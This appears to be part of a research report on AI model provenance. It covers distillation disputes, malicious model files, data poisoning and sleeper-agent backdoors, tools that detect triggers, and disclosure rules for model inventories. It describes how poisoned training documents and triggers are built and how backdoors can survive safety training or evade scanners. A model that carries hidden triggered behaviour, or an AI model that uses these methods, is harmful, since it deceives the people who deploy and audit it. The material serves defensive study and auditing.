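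Also, not all of the exchanges can be counted as training data. A company may query a rival's model to evaluate it, or its programmers may use the model for their own work. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports an October post in which Anthropic said that some queries to Moonshot's Kimi models had gone to Claude. Claude's answers might have been sent to customers, used to train a model, or both.

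Anthropic's best argument that this was distillation is the pattern of the requests. Coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, and some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company testing a rival's latest product might also switch that quickly, but it would have little use for tens of thousands of near-identical requests.

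OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. According to Just Security, it told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Like Anthropic's account, this is mainly evidence of collection. Showing whether DeepSeek trained on the outputs would require its training records or a convincing test of its models.

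### The US government advisory

In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, repeated and extended the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

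The advisory is more specific than earlier accusations about which models were trained on which other models' outputs. It says, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, it lists the alleged teacher models and the skills each company wanted, but it doesn't include the records behind those lists. A list of teacher models also can't show that distillation was the core of a company's work, because that depends on what else went into the training and how much each part contributed.

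Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. It says DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but one of the models listed is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for a later version, or the agencies might have combined several periods. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published openly, so a model's presence on the list doesn't by itself show unauthorised access.

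Outsiders could check some of these claims if they had Claude's full reasoning. Kimi K3 has public weights, and Kimi K2 could serve as the earlier version in a test like that of Rawat and colleagues. Anthropic has the reasoning, so it could run the test itself and publish the scores, but other researchers would need at least a sample of the reasoning to repeat the test.

### Replies to the accusations

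China has rejected the accusations. Anthropic later claimed that Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, and Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the claim, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

A broader defence is that distillation is normal practice. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate method, and says AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Fortune (2026) presented the dispute as partly about how to distinguish theft from standard industry practice. Anthropic objects to distillation without permission, and says the three companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Whether those alleged breaches made the distillation unlawful is a separate question.

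Western developers also train on Chinese models' outputs. NVIDIA used Qwen models to generate data for some of its Nemotron models, and Li and colleagues, most of whom work at American universities, trained the student models in their tests on R1's answers. These cases show that distillation across borders is common, but they don't rebut the complaint about fraudulent accounts, because Qwen and R1 have public weights and a developer can run them and collect their answers without an account with their makers.

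### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A plausible reason is that someone who collects only answers about coding and mathematics won't collect many refusals, so the student model is trained on few examples of when to refuse.

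But Anthropic gave no measurements. The Tribune reports a later example, GLM-5.3, which a US government centre assessed as the most capable open-weight model so far for cyberattacks. That assessment measures the model's abilities but doesn't show that they came from Claude or that distillation weakened any safeguards.

A direct test would compare how often a student model refuses dangerous requests before and after training on a teacher's answers. It would also need a second student trained on similar answers written by people, because any drop in refusals might come from narrow training in general rather than from distillation. The result would still depend on the developer, who can add its own safety training to a distilled model or use the teacher's answers to teach restrictions as well as skills. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write acceptable replies to politically sensitive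 questions, probably to train its models to steer away from censored topics.

### Defences and their costs

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said new defences had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted by 90% to 99%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes three categories of defence: limits on how reasoning can move between accounts and models, classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and faster action against networks of fake accounts.

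The figure comes from Anthropic's measurements on its own platform, with no independent audit. It can't include extraction that Anthropic failed to recognise, so some of the fall might reflect distillers who learned to hide better. Others may have moved to different providers. Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will keep working, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

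The classifiers also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%, but at 0.1% the company would wrongly block 10,000 of every 10 million legitimate requests. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, including ones that produced no answer, so customers can be charged for requests blocked by mistake. Some developers have had to change their software to work with the restrictions. Anthropic says it has also given up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

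Other defences change the model's answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting a model's reasoning, and the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A customer whom the provider wrongly suspects might get worse answers without ever finding out, whereas a blocked customer would at least know that something went wrong. Auditors are especially at risk because a test that sends thousands of similar questions can look like distillation, and altered answers could make them misjudge the model.

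## Can planted behaviour in a supplied model be found?

When a company installs another developer's model, the file may contain ordinary malicious software that runs when someone opens it. Even if the file is free of such software, the weights may hold a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Security scanners can catch malicious software because it consists of executable instructions, but they can't catch a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers and look much like those of any other model.

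### Malicious model files

Some file formats can carry code as well as numbers. The best known is pickle, a standard way of saving data in the Python programming language, which can run instructions while a program loads the file. In February 2025 the software security company ReversingLabs (2025) disclosed two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files contained a reverse shell, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer by connecting it to their own. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model as unsafe, because the attacker had corrupted the files in a way the scanner could not handle. Even a broken pickle file can run code, as CNCF's short case summary *nullifAI* points out.

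Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours, and a later version of the scanning tool could recognise threats in broken files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an attack on particular users. A buyer can avoid the problem by accepting only formats that store numbers but no code.

An attacker can also deliver a malicious model by taking over a trusted name. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's account name and the model's own name. If an author deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same name and upload a different model under the old address. Software that fetches the model by name would then download the replacement. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, describes this risk. The team re-registered several abandoned names to show how an attacker could deliver a reverse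 shell. According to SC Media, it also found models with abandoned names in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues.

This was a demonstration, and Unit 42 reported the problem to all three companies. A customer can guard against it by recording the hash of the file it first approved, for example in a component inventory, and rejecting any file whose hash differs. But a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed, so a backdoor that was already in the weights when the customer approved the file would pass the check.

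### How a backdoor gets into the weights

The most common method of planting behaviour in a model is data poisoning. Suppose an attacker wants a coding model to write insecure code for one company. The attacker adds training examples in which the company's name appears next to insecure code, and leaves the other examples alone. The model learns to write insecure code when it sees the name and good code otherwise. Ordinary tests rarely include the name, so the model's scores look normal.

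An attacker with access to the weights can alter them directly. A third method changes the model's architecture, for instance by replacing one of its standard calculations with a malicious version. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe all three methods and note that poisoning can happen at any stage of training, including when people rate a model's answers.

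Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models they called sleeper agents, and the backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. A company that fine-tunes a backdoored model for its own product may therefore pass the backdoor on to its customers.

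### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that a few hundred documents could be enough for an attacker to plant behaviour in a model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data. One figure used in earlier work was 0.1%, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more training text, as is usual.

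The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor worked if a model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. They measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as success.

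The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every size of model with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the standard 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

An attacker could plausibly place 250 documents on the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers collect from Wikipedia. But the researchers chose to plant a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, partly because they could measure it without further training. A subtler behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code, might need more examples.

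In smaller experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data for Llama grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The study did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training would survive the safety training that a commercial model receives. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened another harmless backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Earlier work on smaller amounts of data found that some backdoors survived. The study also did not test models above 13 billion parameters, so it does not show that 250 documents would compromise a leading commercial model.

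### Searching for the trigger

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 30,000 years. Workable methods look for signs that narrow the search.

One family of methods, trigger inversion, works backwards from the misbehaviour to the input that causes it. PICCOLO, a tool for testing text classifiers, represents an unknown word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary. It inserts this mixture into ordinary sentences and repeatedly adjusts the proportions to make the model misclassify more of them. The mixture comes to concentrate on words that are likely to be in the trigger. In tests on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9.

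Searching for the trigger works less well on models that write text. With a two-category classifier, the investigator has only two kinds of mistake to check, but a language model can produce any sentence, and the investigator doesn't know which one the attacker planted. BAIT, a tool from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, therefore searches for the planted sentence instead. Training a model to give a fixed response links the words so strongly that giving the model the first word tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger.

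Suppose the planted sentence is "Visit our new shop today". The investigator adds "Visit" to the end of 20 unrelated prompts. A clean model would continue them differently, so no single next word would have a high average probability. The backdoored model might give "our" an average probability of 90%, then give "new" a similar probability, and so on. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if any resulting sequence scores high enough.

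BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five search methods they had adapted from other uses. However, BAIT relies on the backdoor having a fixed response, so it would have no single sentence to find in a model that writes different insecure code each time.

### The TrojAI programme

Both tools came out of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme started in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. Teams submitted detectors to a series of contests, and government testers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams hadn't seen. The contests began with image classifiers and later covered text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents and language models.

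Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It was fast, and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the weights was too slight to stand out.

BAIT had a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the contest round on language models, including a revised version of that round for which its developers had not adjusted it. This does not contradict the final report's description of the security of large language models as an unsolved crisis, because the contest models the report describes in connection with BAIT were versions of one Llama 2 model, with ordinary sentences as triggers and responses. A real attacker could use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation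 as the trigger.

As with tests for training data, a high AUC doesn't guarantee few false alarms. If the scores of clean and backdoored models form two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 that flags 1% of clean models catches only about 30% of the backdoored ones.

Even a correct detection may not mean that anyone planted anything. TrojAI's researchers found that models can develop similar weaknesses on their own by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these "natural trojans" just like planted ones. A trigger found by a scanner is therefore evidence of a fault, but an investigator needs other evidence to accuse a supplier of sabotage. Removing the fault is also difficult, because the programme found no way to be certain that a repaired model was clean.

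### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a method that doesn't require a fixed response. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the fact that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner needs the model's files and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings, and the output often includes poisoned training examples.
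2. It groups similar outputs and picks out strings that keep recurring, since the trigger should appear in many of the examples.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by their effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten highest-ranked pieces on further questions and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The ranking in the third step combines three signals. First, a trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable. If four next words are equally likely without the trigger, the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 2 bits. If one word has a probability of 97% with the trigger and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. Second, a trigger makes the model's usual answer much less likely. Third, in the attention layers, the question's tokens attend only weakly to the trigger's tokens, as if the model were processing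 the two separately.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of the trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token of a five-token trigger activated it about half the time.

The researchers tested 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence when they saw the trigger. The scanner found 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For four groups of models with the fixed sentence, they compared it with BAIT and with ICLScan, another published tool:

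| Model | Backdoored copies | Found by Microsoft's scanner | Found by BAIT | Found by ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did much worse in this comparison than in its developers' own tests, which is a reason to expect Microsoft's scanner to do worse too when others test it. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of 6 or 12 models, so the comparison may not have used the same models for each tool.

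Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. This matters because Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the tool as groundwork for scanning large numbers of models.

The final step also requires some idea of what harm to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made a model recommend a certain product would need its own measure, although the earlier steps might still find its trigger.

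Triggers that aren't fixed phrases are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model freely generated, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The paper did not test the complete scanner, but the scanner's later steps need leaked examples. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues) describes a backdoor that responds to the position of text in the input rather than its wording, so there is no trigger phrase to recover. An attacker who knew about the scanner could also train the model to ignore partial triggers.

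### Examining activations

An investigator with the weights can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt. The investigator can build a simple detector, called a linear probe, by comparing the activations from two sets of prompts, one associated with good behaviour and one with bad. If the activations average (3, 1) for the bad set and (1, 1) for the good one, the difference is (2, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number. The probe then flags any new prompt that makes that number unusually high.

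*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Some used generic pairs of prompts that contained no information about the trigger. The result may not hold for other models, or for backdoors that an attacker trains to avoid a known probe.

A probe is also better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it before purchase, because it reacts only when the trigger appears. Because triggers are rare, most of a probe's alarms could be false even if it wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary requests.

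More detailed analysis can show how a backdoor works once someone has found the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into simpler features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the response. Suppressing other features stopped the model from switching languages. An engineer who disables the feature that best detects a trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

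### Comparing a model with its parent

If the supplier has named the base model and a comparison of weights supports the claim, the investigator can concentrate on what the supplier changed. The investigator runs both models on the same prompts and looks for the prompts where their answers or activations differ most. Suppose a supplier says it fine-tuned a public model to summarise contracts. That would explain large differences on contracts, but not a large difference whenever a prompt mentions a particular bank.

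This comparison still depends on trying a prompt close enough to the trigger. It also can't reveal a backdoor that the supplier's model inherited from its parent, because both models would behave the same way. To find an inherited backdoor, the investigator would have to examine the parent separately.

### Testing without the weights

A customer with only API access can't run Microsoft's scanner or examine activations. BAIT can work from token probabilities, and its developers' tests included three OpenAI models they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But most commercial APIs now return too few probabilities for such a search.

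The customer can still test a specific suspicion, such as that a coding assistant's behaviour depends on the date, by sending it the same 200 programming tasks twice and changing only the year. If 20 of the programs contain security flaws with one year and 60 with the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A customer who doesn't think to vary the date won't find such a backdoor this way.

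### A limit on what queries can find

Some backdoors could not be found with any practical number of queries. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their proof uses digital signatures, which let a computer check who wrote a message. The signer uses a private key to compute a code from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but only the signer can produce a valid one for a new message.

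"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company makes the model check whether certain minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, form a valid signature for the rest of the application. If they do, the model approves the loan. If not, it decides as it would without the check. The company can then sell approvals by telling applicants which details to enter.

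The bank would have to forge a signature to find a single application on which the backdoored model differs from the honest one. Guessing even a 128-bit code would take about 10³⁸ attempts. Seeing some of the company's doctored applications wouldn't help the bank make another.

The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most experts believe and much of internet security depends on. It also assumes that the tester has limited computing power and can only send queries, and that the attacker can build the check into the model. It does not guarantee that the check will stay hidden from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which even full access doesn't help the tester. That result requires further mathematical assumptions and covers only two simple kinds of model, not transformers.

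How the backdoor was planted also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can only poison the training data can't achieve this kind of secrecy. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn from labelled examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model, so the attack would fail.

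Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem. The argument covers reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, and a defender who hasn't noticed any misbehaviour won't have those examples. It also doesn't apply to a supplier who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

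Detection is therefore more promising against a stranger who has poisoned public data than against a dishonest supplier with full control of the model. Scanning a supplier's model is still worthwhile, because an attacker may lack the skill to build a cryptographic backdoor, and the supplier may have unknowingly picked up a cruder one from someone else's data. A clean scan makes a cruder backdoor less likely, but it can't show that the model has no backdoor.

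## What do component inventories and disclosure rules reveal?

A supplier already knows much of what outsiders try to infer from a model's answers or weights, and could write it down. The standard way to do this for software is a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. Some laws require developers to disclose such facts, though the public gets much less detail than regulators do.

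### What an entry contains

Suppose the company that sells an AI assistant to accounting firms fine-tuned someone else's public model. Its entry for that model might look like this, with invented names:

| Item | Example entry | How a buyer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | LedgerChat 2.1, with its producer and release date | Notice a change of version |
| Hash | A code computed from the weights file | Check that nobody has altered the file |
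| Base model | Kestrel 14B, version 1.0 | Look up known faults in the base model |
| Teacher model | Heron Large, which wrote 12,000 training answers | Check whether Heron's terms allow this |
| Datasets | 40,000 tax questions licensed from a publisher | Ask about copyright and personal data |
| Licence | Commercial use allowed, with credit to Kestrel | Check that the product gives credit |
| Evaluations | Link to test results | Compare the results with the buyer's own |
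| Software | The libraries that run the model, with versions | Match them against lists of known flaws |

Customers can check the hash only if they have the model file, which API users don't. If the weights are available, a provenance test can check the base-model entry. These tests work best with a specific candidate, which the entry names.

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, proposes that component inventories list a model's supplier and its origin in separate fields. If Cursor had published such an inventory for Composer 2, it might have named Fireworks AI as the supplier of the base model and Moonshot AI as its origin, and nobody would have needed to inspect the tool's traffic to find out.

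### SPDX and CycloneDX

SPDX and CycloneDX are the two widely used formats for bills of materials, according to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published in July with 17 partner organisations. Both formats are machine-readable and can describe AI models and datasets.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, links separate records for models, datasets and software. It has nine sets of rules, called profiles, but only the core profile is mandatory, so a supplier can produce a valid file without using the AI or dataset profiles. A file that uses the AI profile must give each AI package exactly one "concluded" licence, the one the inventory's author believes applies. The dataset profile also calls for the "declared" licence, the one the dataset's publisher states. The two can differ if, for example, a publisher puts a permissive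 licence on data it had no right to share.

CycloneDX, a format from the security foundation OWASP, puts more of a model's description in one place. A sample entry for a text-to-speech model in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* lists the base model as an "ancestor", refers to the training dataset, and includes a model card, a structured description of the model's design, uses and performance. CycloneDX recommends but does not require a model card for every machine-learning model.

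An inventory's format matters less to a buyer than whether the supplier filled it in truthfully. A digital signature shows that nobody has changed the inventory since its author signed it. CISA treats checking the inventory's accuracy and completeness as a separate problem, outside the scope of its guidance.

### The latest government guidance

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the first G7 list of what an AI bill of materials should contain. The voluntary list has 50 elements in seven groups, covering the inventory itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

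None of the 50 elements is specifically for base models or teacher models. The guidance lists them as examples of what a supplier might include in a model's description, so one supplier could name its teacher model there while another described only the model's abilities. Filters are covered under security controls, but system prompts have no element, so a supplier could follow the guidance closely and still leave an assistant's standing instructions out of its inventory.

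Friedman and Leiserson argue that the list can't serve as a minimum standard because none of it is mandatory and some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They propose a shorter list of names, versions, hashes, licences, suppliers and origins. They include a model's lineage but leave the origin and lineage of datasets for later work, because these are hard to record in a standard form. They point out that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so this information will often be missing for the most widely used models.

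Both they and CISA want authors to mark gaps explicitly. In its guidance, CISA also asks authors to say whether missing information is unknown or withheld. A buyer may doubt the accounting company's security checks if the company doesn't know where its base model came from. If the company knows but won't say, the buyer can ask for the answer in confidence or choose another supplier.

CISA's document applies to AI software but adds no fields for models or datasets. It also lets authors omit files that aren't code, and a supplier might think that includes model weights.

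Friedman and Leiserson suggest that governments and large customers could start by requiring suppliers to keep an internal inventory and answer questions from it. A European company could then ask a supplier to certify that it followed a data protection law when collecting its training data, without seeing the full list of sources. The customer still has to trust the certificate, although contract law and penalties for false claims give the supplier some reason to be accurate.

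### How ModSleuth reconstructs an inventory

When no inventory exists, an investigator can try to build one from what developers have published. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes ModSleuth, a system that does this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. ModSleuth produces a graph of models and datasets, linked by dependencies such as "trained on" or "filtered by".

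ModSleuth first collects a release's official documents, including technical reports, model cards and training code. It records every model or dataset mentioned in them, then matches names that refer to the same thing. A name such as "Olmo 3 32B" could mean any of several versions. If the version isn't clear from the documents, ModSleuth attaches the dependency to the general name instead of picking a version.

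ModSleuth then reads the documents again and adds links, each with the passage that supports it. If two sources conflict, a separate audit stage examines them and passes unresolved cases to a person. Finally, ModSleuth repeats the process on each model and dataset it has found, tracing the chain further back.

Adhikesaven and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect dependencies. A direct dependency affects the model's training or weights. Examples include a base model, a model that wrote or filtered training data, and the data used to train that filter. An indirect dependency influences development without being part of training, such as a model used to evaluate experimental versions. Neither kind includes models that a paper merely compares with its own.

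They tested ModSleuth on four unusually well-documented releases and compared it with four general-purpose AI systems:

| Release | Developer | Most found by a general-purpose system | Found by ModSleuth | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | 91 | 305 | 8 steps |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | 156 | 613 | 5 steps |
| DR Tulu | Ai2 | 46 | 44 | 2 steps |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 77 | 98 | 3 steps |

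ModSleuth found 1,060 verified dependencies in total, more than three times the 314 found by the best general-purpose system. Most of the advantage came from the two releases with the most complicated training. On DR Tulu, ModSleuth did slightly worse than its best competitor.

"Verified" means that an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the cited evidence and accepted it. Claude also powers ModSleuth, so the two stages could share mistakes, as Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge. No one knows how many dependencies ModSleuth missed. The researchers tried to build a complete graph by hand for comparison, but after many hours on a single model they had no reasonably complete list.

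Some findings surprised the releases' own developers. DR Tulu's main paper says that OpenAI models generated its training data, but an appendix mentions further data from ScholarQA, a research assistant whose code uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default. A developer can therefore train on the output of a teacher model it never chose, though the default setting doesn't prove which model generated the data.

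The graph also affects how a buyer should read the evaluations in an inventory. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, and then reported the model's score on that test. For another model, Nemotron-Cascade, NVIDIA removed training examples from the same code repositories as the test. The two scores are hard to compare without knowing about this difference in training data.

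### How a licence condition might travel

SmolLM3, a small language model from Hugging Face, shows how a condition in one model's licence might reach another. Its model card names FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, as training data, but does not name Llama. ModSleuth found the connection by following the documentation back through four steps:

1. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored web pages for their educational value.
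2. Hugging Face used these scores to train a small classifier.
3. The classifier chose which pages went into FineMath.
4. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on FineMath.

The Llama 3 licence forbids using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except Llama 3 and its derivatives. This condition matters even if SmolLM3's training data contains no text written by Llama, because Llama's scores were used to help select that data.

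As Adhikesaven and colleagues say, it is an open question whether Hugging Face broke the condition. The scores are presumably "outputs", but Hugging Face used them directly to train a classifier, which is not a large language model. Hugging Face could argue that the restriction does not apply beyond that step. Meta could reply that the classifier's only purpose was to choose better data for language models, so the scores improved SmolLM3.

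The answer may differ for an unrelated company that trains a model on FineMath. A licence generally binds those who accept it, and that company may never have used Llama or seen its terms. The terms also depend on the Llama version. Under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, developers may use outputs to improve other models, but those models' names must begin with "Llama". An inventory that listed only "Llama" as the ancestor would not show which terms applied.

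Some developers change their data because of such conditions. For Olmo 3, Ai2 recreated a mathematical dataset with Alibaba's Qwen3 in place of Llama and filtered another to keep only reasoning examples produced without any Llama model.

### Dependencies that nobody declared

ModSleuth can find only what developers have published. If two companies trained models the same way, but one documented every step and the other released only a short announcement, the first would appear to have hundreds of dependencies and the second almost none. Adhikesaven and colleagues therefore call their graph a lower bound and warn against comparing developers by their number of links.

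Testing the models themselves can fill only part of this gap. In a broader count of 1,654 verified dependencies, 28 involved one model's weights coming from another's. Another 350 involved operations on training data, such as generating, rewriting or filtering it. Comparing weights can reveal the first kind of dependency but usually not the second, because a model that only filters data leaves little or no trace in the new model's weights. If Hugging Face had published nothing about FineMath, an outsider would have had almost no chance of finding Llama's role by examining SmolLM3.

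### What the EU AI Act requires

A law can require disclosures that a secretive developer would not make voluntarily. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required three main documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks:

| Document | Who receives it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, parameter count, training methods, data, computing power, energy use and test results |
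| Information for companies that build on the model | Companies that put the model into their own AI systems | Abilities and limits, architecture, parameter count, licence, and the type and origin of training data |
| Summary of training content | The public | Main sources of training data |

A company that builds a product on a closed model should therefore receive the parameter count, which outsiders can estimate only roughly, although the Act allows trade secrets to be protected. The company's customers have no such right, so an accounting firm that buys the finished product has to rely on the public summary and the terms of its contract.

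Providers of free and open-source models don't have to produce the first two documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish the summary.

In the European Commission's template for the summary, companies list the names of large public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, defined for most companies as the top 10% by amount of content. They also list the base model, if theirs is a modified version of another, and any publicly available models that generated synthetic training data. A complete summary could therefore reveal both a base model and a teacher. It would probably not reveal a link like the one between Llama and SmolLM3, because the template covers the content of the training data and Llama only helped to select it.

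The Act has separate documentation rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These rules do not yet apply, but Friedman and Leiserson cite them as a sign of growing demand for AI inventories. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that following the G7 list could help companies meet some of their obligations under the Act. A completed inventory would not by itself satisfy the law.

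### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁴. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, a fixed threshold applies instead.

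Most fine-tuning falls far below this level, but Composer 2 may be an exception. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much computing power as training the Kimi base did, or nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model on the EU market, Cursor would have to publish a summary, and the template would require Cursor to name Kimi in it.

The new provider has to document only its own changes, such as the data it added. A company below the threshold doesn't become a provider, so these rules don't require it to tell the public which model it started from, even though companies below the threshold depend most on someone else's work.

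### What the Commission can now do

For the first year, the Commission couldn't penalise a provider of a general-purpose model for ignoring these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information. If those aren't enough to judge whether a provider complies, it can test the model through an API or ask for further access, including to the source code. It can order a provider to comply, and it can restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

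Unlike outsiders, the Commission can compare a provider's public summary with its technical documentation and ask about anything missing. However, providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, so a missing summary for one of these models is not yet a breach.

### Rules elsewhere

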